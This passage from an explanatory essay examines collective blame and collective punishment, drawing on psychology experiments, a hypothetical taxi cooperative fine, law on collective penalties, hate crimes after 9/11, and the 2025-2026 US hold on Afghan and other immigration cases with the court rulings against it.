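The winning video also had a likeable speaker and other arguments, so the psychologists designed an exercise that used only the inconsistency. Participants, most of whom were white, read about three mass killings by white men, including Anders Breivik's murder of 77 people in Norway, and learned that each killer had named his white identity as a motive. After each account, participants rated how responsible white Americans were and how responsible they themselves were. They then rated the responsibility of individual Muslims, such as Ahmad, a bank teller in Jordan, for an attack by Muslim extremists. The final question was about Muslims in general.

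Most people rated their own responsibility and that of white Americans close to zero, with an average of about 10. They then gave Muslims an average blame rating of 17.8 for the Paris attacks, compared with 35.5 among people who had not done the exercise. In a second run with 585 people, the averages were 11.7 and 34.1. In the first run, the exercise also slightly reduced support for anti-Muslim policies.

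Another group in the first run guessed what share of recent terrorist attacks in Europe Muslims had committed. Their average guess was 39 per cent, and the researchers then told them that the true figure was under 2 per cent. They blamed Muslims as much as people who had been told nothing, at 37.4. This does not settle whether blame depends on how common an offence is, because the participants learned only the share of attacks that Muslims commit. They were not told the share of Muslims who commit attacks, which would be tiny even if their guess of 39 per cent had been right.

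Inconsistency shows that at least one of two judgements is wrong, but not which one. Participants could also have been consistent by rating white Americans' blame at 36. They lowered the other rating instead, presumably because they were sure of their own innocence. They were right, since they hadn't helped Breivik and couldn't have stopped him, and the same is true of Ahmad and the Brussels attackers. The exercise so led most people towards the right answer. It would mislead people if the two groups really did differ in responsibility, as with a company that covered up a crime and one that reported it.

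Participants may also have held back their criticism without changing their minds. *Partisan Animosity as Blame*, a review of research on political hostility, discusses *standing to blame*, which a person lacks when others can fairly ask "who are you to judge?" People who realise they lack it are more likely to keep their criticism to themselves, and the review suggests that the exercise may have prompted this thought. Participants could also have guessed what the psychologists wanted to hear, because the last question came straight after the others and used the same scale.

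### One month and one year later

A follow-up helps with this last doubt. Bruneau, Kteily and Ana Urbiola (online 2019, print 2020) gave the exercise to white Spaniards and questioned them again after a month and after a year. Reynolds (2019), in *Simple “hypocrisy intervention” reduces collective blaming of Muslims for extremism*, reports that people who had done the exercise rated Muslims' blame for the Brussels attack at 16, compared with 44 for those who had not. The difference was still clear after a month, but after a year there was only a trend in the same direction.

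In the university's own account, *A simple intervention enduringly reduces anti-Muslim sentiment*, Berger (2019) writes more confidently that the effect of the exercise, which takes about a minute, held for a year. He quotes Bruneau as saying that anti-Muslim sentiment was still lower than in the control group. The two accounts are compatible if hostility towards Muslims stayed lower while the difference in blame shrank until chance could explain it.

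Between the first and second rounds, Islamist attackers killed 16 people in Spain. The Spaniards who had done the exercise blamed Muslims less for this attack than the others did, although the exercise had not mentioned it. They had applied the lesson to a new case, which a wish to please the researchers on the day does not easily explain. The exercise worked best on people who generally care about being consistent, which supports Bruneau's explanation. All these experiments dealt with Muslims and terrorism, so they do not show how well the exercise works on people who blame a profession or a company.

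The visitor can test this on the taxi ride by imagining that a driver in their home town overcharges a foreign tourist by €20. Most visitors would be sorry to hear it but would not think that they or the town's other drivers owed the tourist anything. A visitor who still thinks the 39 drivers here owe €20 should be able to name something they did or failed to do that sets them apart from the drivers at home.

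## Deciding whether to sanction the group

A boycott may be the wrong response even if the cooperative is responsible for the €30 fare, and some people would fine the cooperative even if it weren't responsible. The legal scholars Daryl Levinson and George Fletcher each address one of these possibilities. Levinson argued in 2003 that sanctioning members can be worthwhile simply because they are well placed to find and control the culprit, whether or not they share his guilt. Conversely, Fletcher argued that a group's guilt does not by itself entitle anyone to punish it collectively. *Collective punishment* here means a sanction that falls on members whether or not they took part in the offence.

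### Who can see the culprit

The political scientists Fearon and Laitin (1996), in *Explaining Interethnic Cooperation*, asked why ethnic groups that live side by side are usually at peace. In their model, people from two groups meet in pairs and can deal honestly or cheat. Everyone knows which members of their own group have cheated, but nobody can tell members of the other group apart.

Cooperation between groups can survive in two ways. In a *spiral*, one act of cheating makes the victim's whole group stop dealing with the cheat's whole group for a while, and fear of this keeps people honest. In *in-group policing*, the victim's group keeps trading because it expects the cheat's own group to find and punish him.

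A spiral works badly when accidents happen. Suppose the two groups make 400 deals a day and one deal in 1,000 goes wrong by mistake. At least one deal will go wrong on about a third of days, and each time all trade between the groups will stop. Under in-group policing, the same mistake leads to an awkward conversation for one trader. Fearon and Laitin thought that both arrangements exist, but that policing seems to be more common and is often preferable.

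In their model, outsiders therefore have a reason to leave the group alone as long as it deals with its own offenders. Threatening the whole group with sanctions makes more sense when it could control its members but doesn't try.

### A fine on forty drivers

Suppose the town fines the cooperative €400 for every proven overcharge of €20, and the 40 drivers split the bill equally, at €10 each. The 39 drivers who did nothing together pay €390, while the offender still gains €10 from the overcharge. To make him lose money through his own share, the town would have to set the fine above €800, and the others would pay nearly all of it.

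So a fine of €400 can work only if the other 39 stop him. Together they lose €390 each time, so it is worth their spending up to that amount to stop him. But they have to know who he is and have some way to do it, such as voting to suspend him. They also have to act together. If each driver would pay €15 to avoid confronting him, none will do it alone to save €10.

The fine could also lead the drivers to protect the offender, since the office can avoid it by persuading passengers not to complain. The town can reduce this temptation by waiving the fine when the office names the offender. Medieval English neighbours had much the same choice between handing over the offender and paying.

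Fining the driver who overcharged is usually better than fining the group. If a driver gains €20 from each overcharge and inspectors trace one in twenty to the driver, a fine of more than €400 makes overcharging unprofitable, and the other drivers pay nothing. A group fine is worth considering only when outsiders almost never find the culprit and insiders easily can. That is usually not the case with taxis, because a passenger can note the number of the car.

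People who impose group sanctions may not weigh the harms this carefully. Dillbary and Miceli (2023), who set out the economic logic of such sanctions without recommending them, conclude that self-interest and bigotry often motivate enforcers. Even enforcers who want to deter offences tend to discount or ignore what innocent members lose.

### Detecting cheats without identifying them

*Testing the Effectiveness and Endorsement of Collective Punishment*, published in the *European Journal of Personality*, reports six preregistered studies, meaning that the researchers recorded their plans in advance. The studies covered 11,020 participants from Denmark, the United Kingdom and the United States. Four were experiments on cheating and two were surveys. Schild describes the studies in *When everyone pays for the wrongdoings of a few*.

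The experiments used a task called the Mind Game. Participants privately wrote down a number, then saw a random number on the screen and said whether the two matched. Anyone who said yes received money. Nobody could check an individual's answer, but the researchers knew how often the numbers should match by chance.

For example, if the numbers run from one to six, 600 honest players should report about 100 matches. If 200 report a match, about 100 of the 500 who had no match, or 20 per cent, must have lied. The researchers can't tell which of the 200 lied.

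Collective punishment reduced dishonesty by roughly 40 per cent. In the example, the number of liars would fall from 100 to 60. Schild notes that studies of individual punishment have found effects of about the same size. Aarhus University's *Punishing the whole group not just the individual* summarises another experiment, in which penalties aimed at a whole group reduced cheating more than penalties aimed only at individuals.

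A sanction based on such counts can also punish a group in which nobody lied. A rule that fines any group in which a quarter or more of the players report a match would practically never fine a group of 600 honest players, but it would fine a group of 40 honest players about 12 per cent of the time.

### What the fall in cheating shows

Levinson argues that members can watch and restrain one another. Players of the Mind Game can't do this, because neither the other players nor the researchers can see a player's number. The experiments therefore show that collective punishment can work without policing, but they are not evidence that members police one another when they can.

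Players may have been reluctant to cost others money, or they may have taken the threat as a sign that lying was unacceptable. In *The Promises and Perils of Collective Punishment*, Xiao, Lilleholt and colleagues tried to separate the effect of the threat from the effect of that message. They divided 1,556 online players into three conditions. Some faced no punishment. Some knew that everyone would lose money if the group's dishonesty passed a certain limit, though the loss was too small to make lying unprofitable for any one player. The rest were told that dishonesty should not exceed the same limit, but faced no penalty.

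The threat reduced lying, but stating the limit without a threat reduced it even more. Both made players see lying as less acceptable and expect less of it from others. Xiao and colleagues suggest that a penalty can lead people to weigh what they stand to gain or lose, which weakens the message that lying is unacceptable. A player who thinks the group has already passed the limit, or will stay well below it, expects to lose nothing by lying. The town might therefore try posting the proper fare and its expectations at the station before fining anyone.

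The game also leaves out most of what makes collective punishment dangerous. The players were strangers who agreed to take part for small sums, and each could help the group by being honest. A real sanction may fall on people who have no influence over the offender. They may resent whoever punished them and feel closer to the culprit, especially if the two sides were already hostile. *Collective Punishment and Cheating in the Die-Under-the-Cup Task* mentions a theoretical model in which collective punishment may work against criminals but never deters freedom fighters.

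People differ in how willing they are to punish a group. In two surveys during the Covid-19 pandemic, Schild asked Danes whether the government should tighten restrictions on everyone if some citizens broke the rules. Those who followed the rules themselves were more likely to agree, although the tighter restrictions would have applied to them too. People with a stronger tendency to put their own interests above other people's were also more likely to agree. Pereira and van Prooijen (2018), in *Why we sometimes punish the innocent*, found more support for collective punishment when the group looked like a single unit. People are also readier to blame such a group.

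### Punishing people who did nothing

The main moral objection to sanctioning a group is that punishing innocent people is wrong, whatever it achieves. In 1957 the philosopher H. J. McCloskey described a sheriff who could prevent deadly riots by framing an innocent man. Most people think the sheriff should not do it, though it seems he should if only the results mattered. On the objectors' view, a 40 per cent fall in dishonesty can't justify fining 39 honest drivers.

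When the town fines all 40 drivers to put pressure on one of them, the fine is meant to work through the loss to the other 39. Defenders of the fine can reply that ordinary punishment hurts innocent people too, since a prisoner's children lose a parent. But prison is not meant to work through the children's loss, and a judge would gladly avoid it.

A better reply is that some of the 39 drivers may share the blame, because they knew and could have stopped him. But that is a reason to sanction only those drivers, for their own neglect.

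The objection has less force if the members agreed to the arrangement beforehand, for example by accepting statutes that promised refunds. The size and kind of sanction also matter. In January 2026, Italy's interior ministry banned supporters of the football clubs Roma and Fiorentina from travelling to matches until the end of the season, after violent clashes on a motorway. A peaceful fan who misses some matches has a fair complaint, but a much less serious one than someone who loses a job or a home.

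The law against collective punishment is strictest in war. In June 1942, after Czechoslovak agents had killed Reinhard Heydrich, the senior Nazi official in Prague, German forces destroyed the Czech village of Lidice and shot its men. The villagers had no part in killing Heydrich. Article 33 of the Fourth Geneva Convention, adopted in 1949, prohibits "collective penalties and likewise all measures of intimidation or of terrorism". It also bars punishing a protected person for an offence that he or she did not personally commit.

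The Hague Regulations of 1907 banned general penalties on a population for individual acts only where the population could not be regarded as jointly responsible. An occupying army could get round this by declaring a whole village responsible. Article 33 of the Fourth Geneva Convention has no such exception, so an occupier can't justify a collective penalty by arguing that the group was responsible. The International Committee of the Red Cross interprets the ban as covering police and administrative measures as well as court sentences.

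The convention protects mainly civilians in the hands of an enemy or an occupying power. It does not govern football bans, fines on taxi cooperatives or ordinary peacetime immigration policy, so objections to those must rest on other laws or on moral grounds.

### Revenge on whoever is at hand

People often harm uninvolved members of a group without meaning to deter anyone. In 2006 Lickel and colleagues called this *vicarious retribution*, in which someone who was not personally hurt takes revenge for a member of their own group, and the victim may have had no part in the original attack. They argued that strong attachment to one's own group motivates the revenge, while seeing the other group as a unit makes any of its members look like a fair target.

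In a 2008 experiment by the psychologists Lowell Gaertner, Jonathan Iuzzini and Erin O'Mara, one of three strangers rejected the participant. Participants then behaved more aggressively towards all three strangers if the three had seemed like a group than if they had seemed like separate individuals.

Police records show the same thing on a larger scale. The FBI counted 28 anti-Muslim hate crime incidents in the United States in 2000 and 481 in 2001, the year of the September 11 attacks. In a 2014 study of records from four English police forces, Emma Hanes and Stephen Machin found that hate crimes against Asians and Arabs rose almost immediately after September 11 and again after the London bombings of July 2005. These crimes then fell, but were still above their earlier level up to a year later.

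Part of such a rise may be selection bias, because victims are more likely to report an incident, and police to record it as a hate crime, when the subject is in the news. This is very unlikely to explain a seventeenfold increase, but the offenders were still a tiny share of the population.

This kind of revenge can't meet the conditions for a useful sanction. Four days after the September 11 attacks, a man in Arizona shot dead Balbir Singh Sodhi, a petrol station owner, in revenge. Sodhi, a Sikh from India, had no influence over the hijackers, who were already dead, and did not belong to the group his killer blamed.

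### The halt to Afghan immigration cases

On 26 November 2025 a gunman shot two members of the West Virginia National Guard near the White House, killing one and badly wounding the other. Prosecutors charged Rahmanullah Lakanwal, an Afghan who had come to the United States after the American withdrawal in 2021. President Trump called the shooting a terrorist attack and, according to Fortune (2025), criticised the Biden administration for letting in Afghans who had worked with American forces.

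US Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS) decides on asylum, work permits, permanent residence and citizenship. It promptly halted all cases involving Afghans while it reviewed its security checks, according to FOX 10 Phoenix's *USCIS halts Afghan immigration processing after shooting of National Guard members*. The measures soon extended well beyond these cases.

| Date | Measure | Whom it covered |
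|---|---|---|
| Late November 2025 | Halt to all immigration requests | Afghans |
| 27 November 2025 | Problems with a country's records count heavily against applicants | 19 countries |
| 2 December 2025 | Hold on all asylum decisions | Every country |
| 2 December 2025 | Hold on other requests, and new reviews of people approved after arriving since January 2021 | 19 countries |
| 1 January 2026 | The hold and the new reviews extended | 39 countries |

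The government presented the measures as precautions. It did not claim that Afghans as a group were guilty of the shooting or that a hold would make them police one another. The agency cited the shooting and the case of Nasir Ahmad Tawhedi, an Afghan who had pleaded guilty to supporting Islamic State and had planned an attack on Election Day in 2024, as examples of what poor screening could lead to. It also relied on presidential proclamations finding that the listed countries did not supply enough reliable information for the United States to check their citizens. It said it had weighed the delays against national security, and it later lifted the hold for some groups, including doctors.

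There was independent evidence of weak checks. In 2022 the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security reported that officials had admitted some Afghan evacuees without full vetting, partly because names and dates of birth were wrong or missing. One case can be evidence about many when they share a cause, and if a hurried procedure let one dangerous man through, it may have let others through.

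Critics argued that the agency had gone far beyond that cause. In April 2026 Julia Kobick, a federal judge in Massachusetts, found it unreasonable to use the crimes of two people from one country as grounds for measures against applicants from 39 countries and asylum seekers from every country. In June John McConnell, the chief federal judge in Rhode Island, agreed with her and struck the measures down. McConnell (2026), in *Memorandum and Order*, pointed out that the proclamations concerned who may enter the country, while the hold applied mostly to people already admitted. An earlier court had noted that delaying a decision on a dangerous applicant who already lives in the country does not make him less dangerous.

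McConnell also described how the hold harmed people whom nobody had accused of anything. One had passed his medical licensing examinations and started work at a hospital, but had to stop when his work permit ran out. Another was days away from her citizenship interview when the agency cancelled it.

The judge concluded that security was a pretext. He cited a post by the homeland security secretary, Kristi Noem, about countries sending "killers, leeches, and entitlement junkies". The president had shared the post the day before the December hold. The government replied that none of the posts mentioned the measures. A supporter of the policy quoted in Washington Examiner's *Judge rolls back Trump asylum and immigration policies* complained that opponents assume the administration is racist and then treat any policy they dislike as racially motivated. But even if the judge was wrong about the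 motive, he had also found that the agency lacked legal authority and had not properly explained its reasons.

In *Court Order on Hold Policies* (2026), USCIS strongly disagreed with the ruling but said it would follow it. While the appeal continues, the First Circuit's August *Order of Court* (2026) lets the agency resume its new reviews of people it had already approved, but leaves the rest of the ruling in force.

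By November the dispute had moved to deportations. A judge in New York stopped the government from deporting Afghans to Afghanistan or Pakistan for the rest of that week, after its lawyers told her it had no flights planned (ABC News, *Judge temporarily blocks deportation of Afghan nationals*, 2026). *Veterans and Afghan allies march on Capitol Hill* (Tubman, 2026) reports that on Veterans Day former soldiers marched with Afghans who had served beside them to ask Congress for protection. A deportation may rest on a person's own immigration record, so these cases are not simply a sanction for the shooting.

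The two cases are weak evidence of how dangerous Afghans are. The United States has taken in roughly 190,000 since 2021, so two men are about one in 95,000. A government can still reasonably take precautions against a rare danger if the harm is grave, but it has to show that they reduce the danger. Rechecking an applicant's file may reveal something officials missed, whereas leaving the application undecided while the applicant stays in the country only avoids giving a dangerous person a more secure status.

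The choice of group also matters. A review of everyone who came through the rushed checks of 2021 would target the suspected cause and leave out Haitians and Cubans who went through different checks. Even that review might miss the next attacker, because people can turn violent after a check. Reuters reported that the government had granted Lakanwal asylum in April 2025, seven months before the shooting.
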